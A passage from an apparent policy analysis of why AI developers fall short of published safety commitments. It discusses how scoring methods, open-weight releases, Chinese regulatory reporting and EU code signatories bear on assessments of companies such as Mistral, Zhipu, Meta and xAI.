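One explanation for unkept promises is a lack of people who can do the work. The difference in scores between the Frontier Model Forum's members and other Western companies suggests that resources and expert help matter, and no non-Western signatory belonged to the forum when Wang and colleagues did their scoring. Help is now easier to find. METR has written an example framework for developers that are not yet at the frontier, and it offers to advise those that are. A company that had nobody to write a framework in early 2025 could adapt that example today.

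Distance from the frontier can raise or lower a company's score, depending on the method of scoring. In the White House study, companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that made no such models passed automatically. In METR's count, by contrast, the Technology Innovation Institute is listed as not having published, even if none of its models is advanced enough for the thresholds to matter. It could still have published a short document saying so, but failing to write one is a much smaller lapse than releasing a dangerous model untested.

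Developers that release open weights also lose points almost automatically. The index grades companies on whether they prevent users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once users have downloaded the weights. The White House study scores companies on how they protect their weights from theft, and Meta, which was then giving away its main models, scored zero. These low scores reflect a real risk, but a decision to release weights is weak evidence of a company's motives.

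Companies in China may also tell the government things they do not tell the public. A national standard from April 2025 sets out what to test in the security assessments required before release, covering 31 categories of risk, including discrimination and harmful content. Developers of public AI services have therefore probably produced many results that SemiAnalysis would have counted if they had been published. But SemiAnalysis points out that China's binding rules do not require developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities, so reporting to regulators is unlikely to explain the missing tests on biological weapons or loss of control.

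The same problem affects the Western figures. IBM and Mistral have signed the safety chapter of the European code, so either could have sent the AI Office a framework that the public has never seen.

Companies with the same record can take very different public positions on risk. Mistral and Zhipu both promised a framework and published none. According to the index's reviewers, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them, whereas Zhipu's chief executive has endorsed a ban on superintelligence. Publishing a framework is not clear evidence of concern about risk either. xAI has published one, but reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.
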